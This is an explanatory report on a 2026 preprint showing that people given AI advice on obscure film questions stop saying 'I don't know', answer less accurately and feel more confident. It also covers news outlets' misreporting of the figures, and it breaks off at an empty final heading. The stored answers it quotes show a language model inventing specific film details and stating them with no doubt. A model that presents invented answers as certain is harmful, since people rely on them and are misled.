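# Why people stopped saying "I don't know" when given AI advice: the 2026 study by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro

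## What did the study ask, and which ideas does it rest on?

People who can see an AI system's answer to a hard question almost stop saying "I don't know", even when the AI's answer is usually wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants who could see the AI's answers also got fewer questions right than those who worked alone, and they were much more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence.

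The authors posted the paper as a preprint on arXiv, an open repository for research papers, on 15 July 2026. Chiara Marcoccia of the École Normale Supérieure is the first author, and Valerio Capraro of the University of Milano-Bicocca is the contact author. Walter Quattrociocchi works at Sapienza University of Rome. They preregistered four of the five experiments, which means they publicly recorded their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data. The remaining experiment is nearly identical to the first.

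Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro mainly asked whether merely having AI advice available makes people less willing to decline a question, and they predicted that it would. In most of the experiments, they let participants choose whether to see the AI's answer, but in the last one they showed it automatically. In three of the five experiments, some participants also played for small sums. They gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for declining. The researchers expected this money to make people without AI more cautious, and to have less of that effect on people with it.

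### When declining to answer is sound

Philosophers call the state of mind behind an honest "I don't know" suspended judgment. A person in this state neither accepts a claim nor rejects it. Jane Friedman, in *Suspended Judgment* (2013), argues that the state is more than the absence of a belief. Hardly anyone has ever believed or disbelieved that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967. It would be odd to say that everyone else has been suspending judgment about the walk, because they have never thought about it.

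Thinking about it is not enough either. Friedman imagines two readers who meet the question whether her mother sat on the jury of a bank robbery trial in late 1970. Reader A quickly sees that there is no evidence to go on, has no idea, and suspends judgment. Reader B begins to think it over, but then the plumber calls and B forgets the whole thing. Neither reader has a belief about the jury, yet only A has suspended judgment, because only A has settled where to stand. Friedman's phrase for A's attitude is "committed indecision". (The question does have an answer. Women could not serve on juries in Quebec in 1970, so a reader who knew that, and knew where her mother lived, could have ruled the idea out. What A does is right given what A knows.)

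So "I don't know" can be the result of a good decision. Friedman quotes the evidentialists Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who hold that a person is justified in believing a claim when the evidence supports belief better than it supports disbelief or suspending judgment. Someone who has never seen the film *Bend It Like Beckham* has no evidence that favours red over blue as the colour of the team's uniform, so "I don't know" is the response that fits the evidence. Capraro makes a similar case in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, where he calls the capacity to say "I don't know" a "recognition of the limits of our own knowledge".

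An online survey can't observe anyone's state of mind, so the researchers classified what people typed. They counted "I don't know", a blank reply and random typing as suspension of judgment, and any real attempt at an answer, even one as tentative as "green?", as an answer. This rule is sensible for coding thousands of short replies, but it can both overcount and undercount suspension of judgment as Friedman describes it. A participant who leaves a box empty to finish the survey faster resembles reader B, who merely dropped the question. Friedman also allows that a person who suspends judgment may still lean one way, so someone who types "green?" may well be undecided and guessing. In the experiments, suspension of judgment means declining to answer, and its rate is a share of responses, not of people.

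### From confidence to an answer

Friedman (2017) remarks in *Why Suspend Judging?* that philosophers have generally said very little about the purpose of suspending judgment. Psychologists who study memory can point to at least one practical benefit, which is that people who are allowed to withhold answers are right more often when they do answer.

This research belongs to the study of metacognition, which covers how people judge and regulate their own thinking, including whether they know enough to answer. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student taking an exam, who picks which questions to answer, divides the time between them and estimates a score before handing in the paper. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, distinguish monitoring, in which a person judges how likely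 a candidate answer is to be right, from control, in which the person decides whether that is likely enough to give the answer. Both happen after a person recalls an answer and before they report it, so the accuracy of what people report depends on more than how good their memory is, as Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) stress.

The answering threshold is the level of confidence above which a person gives an answer instead of declining. Suppose a stranger asks you the way to the station, and you are about 60 percent sure that it is the second turning on the left. If she is out for a stroll, you will probably say "second left, I think". If she is running for the last train, you may tell her to ask someone else. Your memory of the streets and your confidence in it are the same in both cases, but your threshold is higher in the second because a wrong answer would do her more harm.

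Declining to answer can also reduce the number of correct answers a person gives, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone faces ten questions, knows the answers to four, and has a one-in-six chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If she has to answer everything, she will get about five right. If she declines whenever she would be guessing, she gives four answers, all of them right. Her accuracy when answering rises from about 50% to 100%, but her overall accuracy, counted over all ten questions, falls from about 50% to 40%. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same trade-off in their experiments and simulations, where freedom to withhold answers made reports substantially more accurate but generally reduced the number of correct answers. The size of both effects depended on the incentive to be accurate and on how well people monitored themselves. Someone who cannot tell which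 answers she knows and which she is guessing gains little from being allowed to decline.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, shows how well someone monitors their own knowledge. If a person says "70 percent sure" about a hundred answers and about seventy of them are right, she is well calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from knowledge. Someone who knows almost nothing about a subject is perfectly calibrated if she expects to get a quarter of the answers right and does. An expert who is certain of every answer but right nine times in ten is overconfident.

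If monitoring (judging how likely an answer is to be right) is separate from control (deciding whether to give it), a fall in the number of "I don't know" replies has two possible explanations. The AI's answer may make people more confident, so that more of their answers clear the same threshold. Or it may lower the threshold, so that people give answers they would have withheld before at the same level of confidence. A count of declined questions can't distinguish between the two. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest in their abstract that AI may alter the threshold.

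### Taking advice, and taking too much of it

Neither Friedman's readers nor the student in the exam had an adviser. Psychologists who study advice usually have people write down a first estimate, show them someone else's and let them revise. The weight on advice is how far they then move:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose you estimate the distance between two cities at 300 kilometres, your adviser says 400, and you settle on 330. You moved 30 of the 100 kilometres towards the advice, so your weight on advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it fully. Experimenters can calculate this weight only if they collected a first estimate before giving the advice.

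In most of this research, people adjust their estimates too little in response to advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal (2006) for the typical shift, about a third of the way towards the adviser's estimate. Moving halfway would have given better estimates. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, a University of Milano-Bicocca news item of July 2026 about another study, similarly reports that advice improves people's performance, but by less than it could. One cause is egocentric bias, the habit of giving one's own judgment too much weight. Another is that people who accept that an adviser generally knows more than they do keep deciding that the present case is an exception. From this literature alone, one would expect participants in the film experiments to be rather reluctant to follow advice.

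Research on machines has identified the opposite problem, automation bias, which is over-reliance on an automated aid in place of one's own checking. Examples are a driver who follows satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign and a pilot who misses a fault because no alarm went off. The term comes from work on cockpits and control rooms, where the aid is usually right and the operator gradually stops checking. Because the term describes a failure to check, a wrong answer given with a machine's help does not by itself prove automation bias. The person must also have been able to do better by checking or by using what she already knew.

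Marcoccia and colleagues use the word "epistemia", from earlier work by Quattrociocchi and others, for the tendency to accept the output of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because it sounds plausible and coherent, without verifying it. They add that a person can notice uncertainty and hold back, whereas a model must always produce some output. They argue that people who hand a judgment to a model may take over its inability to hold back. This contrast between people and models is a little too sharp, because a model's output can be "I'm not sure". Their argument needs only the weaker point that models often answer confidently without a good basis, which is easy to show with obscure film details.

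### The gap, and the case for wrong advice

Many earlier experiments gave people wrong AI advice and measured whether they answered correctly, and sometimes how confident they were. The most similar to this study is Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's 2026 work on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. These experiments did not measure whether people would have declined to answer.

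The omission matters because counting only correct answers misses part of the harm from wrong AI advice. Suppose Anna and Ben both copy an AI's wrong answer. Without the AI, Anna would have answered correctly and Ben would have written "I don't know". The score reflects Anna's loss but not Ben's, because he scores zero with or without the AI. Yet Ben has gone from recognising that he didn't know to stating something false, which is worse if somebody relies on his answer. To detect this change, an experimenter has to let people decline to answer and count how often they do. Koriat and Goldsmith had done this with people answering from memory, and Marcoccia and colleagues did it with people given AI advice. They propose using the rate of declining to measure over-reliance, alongside the errors that automation researchers already count.

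The oddest feature of the design is that the authors deliberately looked for questions the AI would get wrong. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, people who would otherwise have declined to answer would have copied its answers, "I don't know" would have almost disappeared, and accuracy would have risen. Those people would have had good reason to answer, just as someone does after looking a fact up in an encyclopedia. An experiment with good advice therefore cannot distinguish sensible use of a tool from over-reliance on it.

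The authors therefore chose visual details from films, a subject on which language models tend to hallucinate, or make up answers. In the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*, for example, the character Asenath has a pet cat, but the model's answers in the experiments included a monkey, a falcon and a dove. Answers like these don't give people better information, so the authors conclude that the drop in "I don't know" "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

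That is true of the tool, but perhaps less true of the people using it. Whether a choice is sensible depends on what the person could have known at the time, and the procedure the authors describe has no step where participants learned how often the model was wrong. A participant whose chatbot had served her well all year might reasonably have expected it to know about a cartoon cat. Her trust would have been misplaced on these six questions, but not foolish in general. Giving participants wrong advice shows the harm of relying on a bad adviser, and it rules out the explanation that people gave up "I don't know" because they had learned something. It is harder to say whether they were careless without a record of how reliable they thought the AI was, and the authors list trust in the AI as one of several mechanisms that their experiments do not separate.

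## How did the five experiments work, and what happened to "I don't know"?

### One participant's session

Participants in Study 1a signed up through Prolific, a website where people fill in researchers' questionnaires for pay, and received a base fee of £0.30. They saw six questions about films and could answer each in their own words or decline. In the AI condition, they could also put each question to an AI tool before responding. If they did, the survey software sent the question to a language model with an instruction to answer briefly, then showed them the reply. Participants in the baseline had no AI to ask. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should differ only in access to the AI.

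Participants never learned which model they were consulting. It was Step 3.5 Flash, which Marcoccia and colleagues picked because it was easy to build into their survey software. Its developer, StepFun, reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that the model performed about as well as leading models of the time on mathematics, coding and tasks that require using other software. But it is much worse at recalling facts. The base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

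From Study 1b onwards, the authors replaced the live model with stored answers. For each question, they kept three of the answers Step 3.5 Flash had given in Study 1a, and participants who asked for advice saw one of the three at random.

| Question | Replies that count as correct | The three stored AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| What animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*? | Sea monster, griffin, monster, dragon, bird | Boar; crocodile; wolf |
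| What is Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*? | Crown, milkmaid, German, Heidi or halo braid; a braid around her head | Finger waves; two braids coiled above the ears; loose waves |
| What colour is the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*? | White and red; white; red | Blue; yellow with black trim; white with dark blue trim |
| What vehicle does Monica drive in *Like a Cat on a Highway*? | A blue 2008 Toyota Aygo; also "a Toyota", "an old car" or just "a car" | 2007 Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo Giulia; 1960 Fiat 600 Multipla |
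| What colour is the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's *Momo*? | Green, brown or blue | Grey; yellow with black patterns; green |
| What pet does Asenath have in *Joseph: King of Dreams*? | A cat | Monkey; falcon; dove |

The answers about Monica's car illustrate what participants were reading. One describes a 2007 Fiat 500 and adds that the car reflects Monica's practical and resourceful character. Another gives her an Alfa Romeo and names Monica Bellucci as the actress, although the role is played by Paola Cortellesi. The third describes a small, colourful, vintage Fiat. All three are specific and express no doubt. A participant who saw only one of them could not have noticed that the model's answers contradicted each other.

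The authors call the stored answers incorrect, but two of the 18 could earn a point under their own marking scheme. One gives the turtle's colour as green, which the scheme accepts. Another describes the football kit as white shirts with blue trim, and a participant who typed "white" would have scored. The other 16 are wrong. This hardly weakens the test, but someone who copied the AI every time would still have got a point now and then.

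### What changed from one study to the next

Study 1a, with 314 participants, compared people who could ask the live model with people who could not. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, perhaps because of overload. The researchers doubted that this could explain much, but they ran Study 1b, with 310 new participants, to remove the problem. It was the first to use the stored answers, so everyone who asked for advice got some.

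Neither of these experiments penalized wrong answers. In Study 2, with 812 participants, the researchers added stakes of ten cents an answer. They compared four groups: AI and stakes, AI only, stakes only, and neither. They also asked everyone to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question.

Study 3 (843 participants) repeated Study 2 with two changes. In Study 2, the researchers had explained the payment rule only once, at the start, and they worried that people had forgotten it, so they showed a reminder on the screen with every question. They also dropped the confidence ratings because they suspected that asking for them had encouraged people to guess.

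Study 4 (853 participants) was the same as Study 3 except that the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. It tested whether the effect depended on people choosing to ask, since search engines and writing assistants increasingly offer unrequested AI suggestions.

The table gives the share of responses in which participants suspended judgment.

| Study | Stakes | Baseline | AI condition | Difference in percentage points |
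|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | 29.3 |
| 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | 41.0 |
| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 15.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 19.3 |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 30.0 |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 32.9 |
| 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 33.3 |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 32.2 |

In Study 1a, the average person in the baseline declined about two of the six questions, while the average person in the AI condition declined fewer than one in twelve. All eight differences are far larger than chance could plausibly produce. People also often guessed without any AI. In every experiment, the baseline groups attempted more than half of the questions, even though these were obscure. Two were about Italian films that few Americans will have seen, and from Study 1b onwards participants were recruited only in the United States.

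Study 2 had an unusually low baseline. If the confidence ratings lowered it, as the authors suggest, it should have risen once they were removed. Among people with neither AI nor stakes, suspension rose from 17.3% in Study 2 to 31.7% in Study 3, which had no ratings. The ratings were the only planned difference between these two groups, but the experiments used different people, so the result is only suggestive. A rating may encourage guessing by giving people another way to admit ignorance. Someone who types "blue" and rates her confidence at 5 out of 100 has effectively said she doesn't know, but the coding rule counts her reply as an answer. The Study 2 suspension figures therefore probably miss some of the doubt people expressed.

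### Having the AI and using it

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro write that "merely having access" to AI nearly eliminated suspension. This accurately describes what they randomised. They compared everyone who could ask for advice with everyone who couldn't, whether or not a given participant asked, which is the right comparison because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't. But almost everybody asked almost every time. Participants who had AI and no stakes did so on an average of 5.44 of the six questions in Study 2 and 5.27 in Study 3. So the experiments mostly compare people who were looking at an AI answer with people who were not, and they provide little evidence about whether having AI available without using it would make someone less willing to say "I don't know".

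The published averages put a rough upper limit on how often people declined to answer when they hadn't requested advice. In Study 3, participants with AI and no stakes requested no advice on about 12% of questions, and they declined 1.7% of all questions. Even if they had seen no advice on any of the questions they declined, they would have declined only 14% of the questions they handled alone, compared with 31.7% in the baseline. Merely having the advice button may not explain this gap, because people probably skipped it mostly on questions where they felt sure of the answer, and they had little reason to decline those anyway.

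Study 4 removed the choice of whether to ask for advice. Without stakes, the rate of "I don't know" answers was 1.2%, similar to the 1.7% in Study 3, so the effect does not depend on people having committed themselves by asking.

Making AI harder to avoid can matter more in other settings. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on an online experiment with 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants could chat with an AI model about a decision, while others had to send it at least one message before answering. In one scenario, a taxi driver picks the route with the better record and arrives late. Without AI, this bad luck raised the share of people who would switch to the worse route next time by 32 percentage points. The rise was 10 points among people who had to consult the AI, significantly less than among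 those who could choose whether to use it. The film experiments left little room for such a difference because nearly everyone who could use AI already did.

BIT also had a dropout problem that could have undermined the film experiments. Its AI took up to ten seconds to reply, and people gave up. The survey was finished by 94% of the group without AI, but by 70% of those who had to consult it. When one group loses many more people than another, the remaining groups may no longer be alike, and a difference in their answers may reflect who stayed. Marcoccia and colleagues analysed only complete responses and do not report how many people dropped out of each group. However, their statistical tables show how many finished: 396 without AI and 416 with it in Study 2, 419 and 424 in Study 3, and 415 and 438 in Study 4. People were assigned to groups at random, so heavy dropout among those given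 AI would have made their groups smaller, but those groups were slightly larger. Using stored answers, which people didn't have to wait for, probably helped.

### Did money bring "I don't know" back?

Under the payment rule, a participant who wanted to earn as much as possible should have answered only when she thought she was more likely right than wrong. If her chance of being right is p, answering earns her on average

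10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

which is positive only when p is above one half. At 30% confidence, she loses four cents on average by answering, whereas declining costs nothing. Without stakes, a guess is free, and money gives her no reason to prefer either course.

Six wrong answers would cost 60 cents, which is more than the base fee, and the paper does not explain what happened to someone who lost more than she won. If her total could not fall below zero, a participant who expected to do badly had less to lose from another guess, and so less reason to decline to answer than the formula implies.

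The authors' main preregistered prediction, in Studies 2, 3 and 4, was that AI would blunt the effect of stakes on suspension, because a fluent answer on the screen would tempt people to reply even when a mistake cost them money. They tested it with a regression, which here amounts to splitting the average suspension rate into four parts:

suspension = a + b × AI + c × stakes + d × (AI × stakes)

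AI and stakes each take the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The number a is the rate with neither, b is the change that AI brings when there are no stakes, and c is the change that stakes bring when there is no AI. The last number, d, is the interaction. It gives the difference between the effect of stakes on people with AI and their effect on people without it. If AI blunts the effect of stakes, d is negative. For Study 3, in percentage points, the result was

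suspension = 31.7 − 30.0 × AI + 8.9 × stakes − 2.8 × (AI × stakes)

In Study 3, stakes raised suspension by 8.9 points in the baseline and by about 6 points in the AI condition. The 2.8-point gap between these effects, called the interaction, was in the predicted direction but could easily be noise (p = .506, where researchers usually look for a value below .05). The interaction was −3.4 points in Study 2 (p = .312) and +1.2 points in Study 4 (p = .784). The prediction therefore failed in all three experiments, as the authors say. The simpler expectation, that stakes would increase suspension among people without AI, had only slightly more support. Suspension rose by 3.8, 8.9 and 4.8 points in the three experiments, but only the rise in Study 3 was statistically significant.

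Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro conclude that AI and stakes "acted largely independently". This is a reasonable summary of the averages, but three non-significant results are not enough to support so strong a claim. The researchers chose their sample sizes to detect an interaction that is small by statistical convention. Given the scatter in the data, that meant a 95% chance of detecting an interaction of about 12 points in Study 2 and about 15 points in Studies 3 and 4. Stakes never moved the baseline by more than 9 points, so even if AI had eliminated their effect, the samples would have been too small to detect the interaction reliably. Averaging the three estimates, weighted by precision, gives an interaction of about −2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to +2, so AI may have blunted the effect of stakes somewhat or not at all.

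With the reminders on screen, stakes still raised suspension in the AI condition, from 1.7% to 7.8% in Study 3 and from 1.2% to 7.1% in Study 4. Both increases are clearly beyond chance. The Next Web reported the change as 3% to 8%, which combines the starting figure from Study 1b with the final figure from Study 3.

Whether two effects simply add up also depends on the scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a paper on why people tend to believe repeated claims, points out that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* explains that proportions need particular care in memory tests because the share of items people recall need not rise in step with the memory process behind it. The same holds for the share of questions people decline. Hardly anyone in the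 AI condition was declining already, so a rise of 6 points there is a much bigger relative change than a rise of 9 points in the baseline. In Study 3, stakes multiplied the odds of declining by about 1.5 without AI and by about 5 with it. In Study 4, the factors were about 1.2 and 6. On this scale, stakes had more effect on people with AI, the opposite of the prediction. These ratios are unreliable because the starting rates are so close to zero, but they are a good reason not to read much into the missing interaction in either direction.

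Even with money at stake and a reminder at every question, people with AI declined to answer only 7 or 8% of the time, compared with about 40% for people without it.

### What people did when wrong answers cost money

Stakes also made people ask the AI less often. When they didn't ask, they mostly supplied their own answers rather than admitting they didn't know. In Study 2, average requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, while the average number of questions people declined to answer rose by about 0.02. In Study 3, requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53, while the number declined rose by about a third of a question.

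In Study 4, the AI's answer was always on the screen. Stakes still raised the rate of "I don't know" responses by 6 points, as much as in Study 3, so a small number of people read the AI's confident answer and still said "I don't know."

Money may not fully explain this. One part of the payment rule is that declining costs nothing, so repeating the full rule at every question also reminds people that they may decline. In Study 2, where the rule was explained only once, stakes had no detectable effect on suspension. The increases in the AI condition came with the repeated reminders. The authors think the reminders made the incentive more salient, and they may be right. But no group was reminded that declining was allowed without also having money at stake, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. The distinction matters in practice because adding a line of text is cheaper than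 paying people to be careful.

### How sound is the count?

The results above depend on sorting nearly 19,000 typed replies into answers and non-answers, which two of the authors did by hand. They agreed on the rule beforehand, report that their decisions matched almost completely, and settled the few mismatches by discussion. They also planned to check their work with the language models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the idea because both were unreliable at the task. The paper does not mention whether the coders knew which group a reply came from. This can't matter much for most replies, since "I don't know" leaves little room for interpretation.

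A more serious worry is that Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report a single rate for explicit admissions of ignorance, blank replies and random typing. Suppose a participant doesn't care about the questions and just wants her £0.30. In the baseline, she can finish fastest by leaving the box empty or hitting a few keys, which the coders record as a suspension of judgment. In the AI condition, she can type "boar" with hardly more effort, and they record an answer. She is equally indifferent in both cases, and her indifference has little to do with knowing the limits of her knowledge. If there were many such people, part of the drop in suspension would come from AI giving bored participants something to type. Separate counts for "I don't know" and for blank or random replies would show how large that part is.

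The coders counted hedged guesses such as "green?" as answers, which probably had the opposite effect. People without advice have more reason to add a question mark than people who have just read a confident reply. If they did so more often, the baseline group expressed more doubt than its suspension rate shows, and the difference in expressed doubt between the groups was larger than the table suggests.

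The wording of the invitation to decline also affects how often people decline. According to the paper, participants answered "where possible" and could decline at any point. The full instructions are not in the article but on the project's page at the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research materials. People taking surveys tend to assume they are expected to answer, so a prominent line such as "if you don't know, please say so" would probably raise suspension, and a passing mention would lower it. Wording that is the same for everyone can't by itself create a difference between the groups, but it can change the size of the difference. The gap of about 30 points in most of the experiments could therefore be larger or smaller with different instructions.

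The lack of preregistration for Study 1b matters less. It used the same outcome, coding rule and test as Study 1a, so the authors had little room to choose a flattering analysis, and the four preregistered experiments found differences in the same direction. However, Study 1b produced the largest difference of the five, so Studies 1a, 3 and 4 give a more typical figure.

The preprint also contains some slips. The notes under some tables give 831, 863 and 876 participants for Studies 2, 3 and 4, where the text gives 812, 843 and 853. The 831 counts Study 2 responses before the authors removed duplicates. The p-value for the interaction in Study 2 is .312 in one place and .274 in another. One sentence about Study 4 describes stakes as improving accuracy when AI advice is "unavailable", although the data show the improvement only when it was available. The suspension rates are the same in the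 text and the tables.

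## Where do the headline figures come from, and how wrong and how confident were people?

News reports mostly described the study with three pairs of numbers. When people had AI advice, "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All six numbers match results in the paper, but each pair comes from a different comparison, and no single experiment produced all three.

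| Headline figure | Where it comes from | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" falls from 44% to 3% | Study 1b, 310 participants | 43.6% and 2.6% of responses |
| Accuracy falls from 27% to 9% | Studies 2, 3 and 4 pooled, groups without stakes, 1,224 participants | 27.5% and 9.2% of questions |
| Confidence rises from 30% to 76% | Study 2, groups without stakes, 388 participants | Average ratings of 29.6 and 75.9 out of 100 |

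Study 2 is the only experiment that measured suspension of judgment, accuracy and confidence together. In its groups without stakes, suspension fell from 17.3% to 1.4%, overall accuracy fell from 27.6% to 10.0%, and confidence rose (see the table). So the people whose average confidence was 30 declined to answer about one question in six, rather than nearly half.

The 44% and the 30 may not be compatible, because rating their confidence may have encouraged people in Study 2 to guess. People in Study 1b gave no confidence ratings, and might have declined to answer much less often if they had.

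Study 1b also had the largest drop in "I don't know" answers of the five experiments. In a plain average of all five comparisons without stakes, the share of these answers fell from about 33% to 3%. In the groups behind the accuracy figures, it fell on average from about 28% to 1%. Either pair of figures would have been a fairer headline, and both still show that people almost stopped saying "I don't know".

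### How news reports joined the figures

Four days after the preprint appeared, The Next Web gave the three pairs of figures in consecutive sentences without mentioning that they came from different experiments. The confidence figures, 30 without AI and 76 with it, are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, but the article put percent signs on them, so a reader could easily think they were the percentages of people who felt confident. An average of 30 could mean that everybody chose 30, or that three people in ten chose 100 and the rest chose 0.

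ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* soon repeated all three pairs of figures. Its headline describes a lower score on six film questions as a loss of intelligence, which the experiments did not measure. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence*, has an AI-generated summary with the same figures for "I don't know" and accuracy. A note, also AI-generated, classifies the study as an incident involving harm to "cognitive health". But the participants answered six questions in one sitting, and the experiments did not test for any lasting effect.

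The 3% and 44% are shares of responses, but TechRadar's *'For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important'* reported them as shares of participants. Each person answered six questions. With AI, 2.6% of responses were "I don't know", so the share of people who gave that answer at least once could be anywhere from 2.6%, if they gave it all six times, to about 16%, if nobody gave it more than once.

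The researchers chose the model for convenience and looked for questions it would get wrong. TechRadar also wrote, incorrectly, that they purposely used a less accurate model.

Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* appears to describe the same experiments but credits them to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. Researchers from those institutions published a survey on AI and critical thinking in 2025, which the preprint cites, so the writer may have confused the two studies. The article also reports that accuracy "stagnated", but it fell by about two thirds.

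Reports of what happened when money was at stake have a similar problem. The Next Web reported that "I don't know" responses rose from 3% to 8%, and ProPakistani repeated this, but the comparison mixes Studies 1b and 3. Both outlets also compared the rise with Study 1b's baseline of 44%. Within Study 3, the rise was 6 points rather than 5, and the matching baseline with money at stake was 40.7%. Mixing the studies makes the effect of money look slightly smaller than it was.

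Both outlets also reported that accuracy rose from 9% to 16%, which is better supported. The three AI groups with stakes averaged 15.9%, but they should be compared with the baseline groups with stakes, which averaged about 29%, rather than with the 27% figure.

### Did confidence double, or rise two and a half times?

The researchers write in the abstract that confidence "nearly doubled" and in the discussion that it was roughly two and a half times as high. Both statements fit Study 2, but for different groups.

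| Study 2 | Confidence, baseline | Confidence, AI condition | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without stakes | 29.6 | 75.9 | 2.6 | 46 |
| With stakes | 37.7 | 73.5 | 1.9 | 36 |

The discussion refers to people without stakes. The abstract doesn't specify a group, but "nearly doubled" fits only the people with stakes. Yet the same sentence says that people with AI were correct "about a third as often", which fits only the groups without stakes. When there were stakes in Study 2, people with AI were correct about half as often (17.3% against 33.4%). So the sentence seems to combine the accuracy result from the groups without stakes with the confidence result from the groups with stakes. Capraro did the same when he told The Next Web that "the accuracy was only one third, but they were twice as confident".

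A consistent summary of Study 2 would be that, without stakes, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it and two and a half times as confident. With stakes, they were right about half as often and twice as confident.

The ratio fell mainly because stakes raised confidence by 8 points among people without AI. Among people with AI, confidence fell by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. So the risk of losing money for a wrong answer did not make people with AI noticeably less confident, at least in the one experiment that tested this.

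Differences in points are a safer guide than ratios such as "twice as confident", because a person who chose 60 may not feel twice as sure as a person who chose 30.

### How often were people right?

The next table gives overall accuracy, which the paper reports, and accuracy when answering, which anyone can calculate from the published averages:

accuracy when answering = overall accuracy ÷ (1 − share of responses that suspended judgment)

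In the Study 3 baseline without stakes, for example, people got 27.8% of all questions right and declined to answer 31.7%. They attempted the other 68.3%, so their accuracy when answering was 27.8 ÷ 68.3, or about 41%.

| Study | Stakes | Overall accuracy, baseline | Overall accuracy, AI | Accuracy when answering, baseline | Accuracy when answering, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 27.6% | 10.0% | 33% | 10% |
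| 2 | Yes | 33.4% | 17.3% | 42% | 18% |
| 3 | No | 27.8% | 10.5% | 41% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 26.9% | 16.0% | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 27.1% | 7.2% | 41% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 27.1% | 14.3% | 45% | 15% |

People with AI advice had lower overall accuracy in all six comparisons, and the differences were far larger than chance could explain. Their accuracy was 17 to 20 percentage points lower without stakes and 11 to 16 points lower with them.

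"A third as accurate" understates the problem for anyone relying on the answers. In Study 3, when people without AI answered rather than saying "I don't know", they were right about 41% of the time. People with AI were right about 11% of the time when they answered, a little over a quarter as often. In Study 4, they were right less than a fifth as often as people without AI.

The number of wrong answers shows the harm more directly than accuracy does. In Study 3 without stakes, the average person in the baseline got 1.7 of the six questions right and 2.4 wrong, and declined to answer 1.9. The average person with AI got 0.6 right and 5.3 wrong, and declined to answer 0.1. That is about 2.8 more wrong answers per person, of which about 1.0 comes from the fall in correct answers and the other 1.8 from the fall in "I don't know" replies. The accuracy headline therefore leaves out most of the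 increase in wrong answers, though these averages can't show what any one participant would have written without the AI.

### What the baseline got right

The marking was generous, which may help explain why people without AI got more than a quarter of these obscure questions right. Someone who had never heard of the films could have scored three out of six by typing "green" for the turtle, "white" for the football kit and "a car" for Monica's vehicle.

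This generosity also affects the comparison with AI. A person who typed "a car" scored a point, but a person who copied "Fiat 500" from the AI did not. If everyone without AI wrote "a car" and everyone with AI named the wrong model, this one question would lower overall accuracy by 17 points, about as much as the whole fall in Studies 2 and 3 without stakes. That surely didn't happen, since many people declined or guessed something else. But we can't tell from an average over six questions how much of the fall came from people giving a specific, false answer instead of a vague, correct one. The specific answer is still false, and a reader might well trust it more, but the lost point doesn't mean that the person would have known what Monica drives without AI.

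Without stakes, the AI groups scored between 7.2% and 10.5%, close to what the AI itself would have scored. Someone who copied a randomly chosen stored answer to each question would have scored about 6% on average if only the green turtle counted as correct, and about 11% if the white shirts with blue trim did too. With stakes, the AI groups scored between 14.3% and 17.3%, and the researchers attribute the improvement to people overriding the advice more often.

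Without AI, stakes raised overall accuracy by about 6 points in Study 2, but not in Studies 3 or 4. People in Study 2 may have tried harder or searched for the answers online. The researchers did not record whether participants consulted other sources, so it is hard to know why the result did not recur.

People without AI also seem to have declined mostly questions they would have got wrong. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of questions they declined from 31.7% to 40.7%, but their overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Declining questions at random would have lowered it by about 4 points. The baseline group without stakes declined 17.3% of questions in Study 2 and 31.7% in Study 3, but its overall accuracy was almost exactly the same in both, so the extra answers in Study 2 were apparently almost all wrong.

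This evidence is imprecise because the change in accuracy in Study 3 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and Studies 2 and 3 used different people. Still, it suggests that "I don't know" was often a sound response here. Koriat and Goldsmith generally found that people who withheld answers gave up some correct ones, but these participants gave up few, if any, when they declined to answer more often.

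### Confidence compared with accuracy

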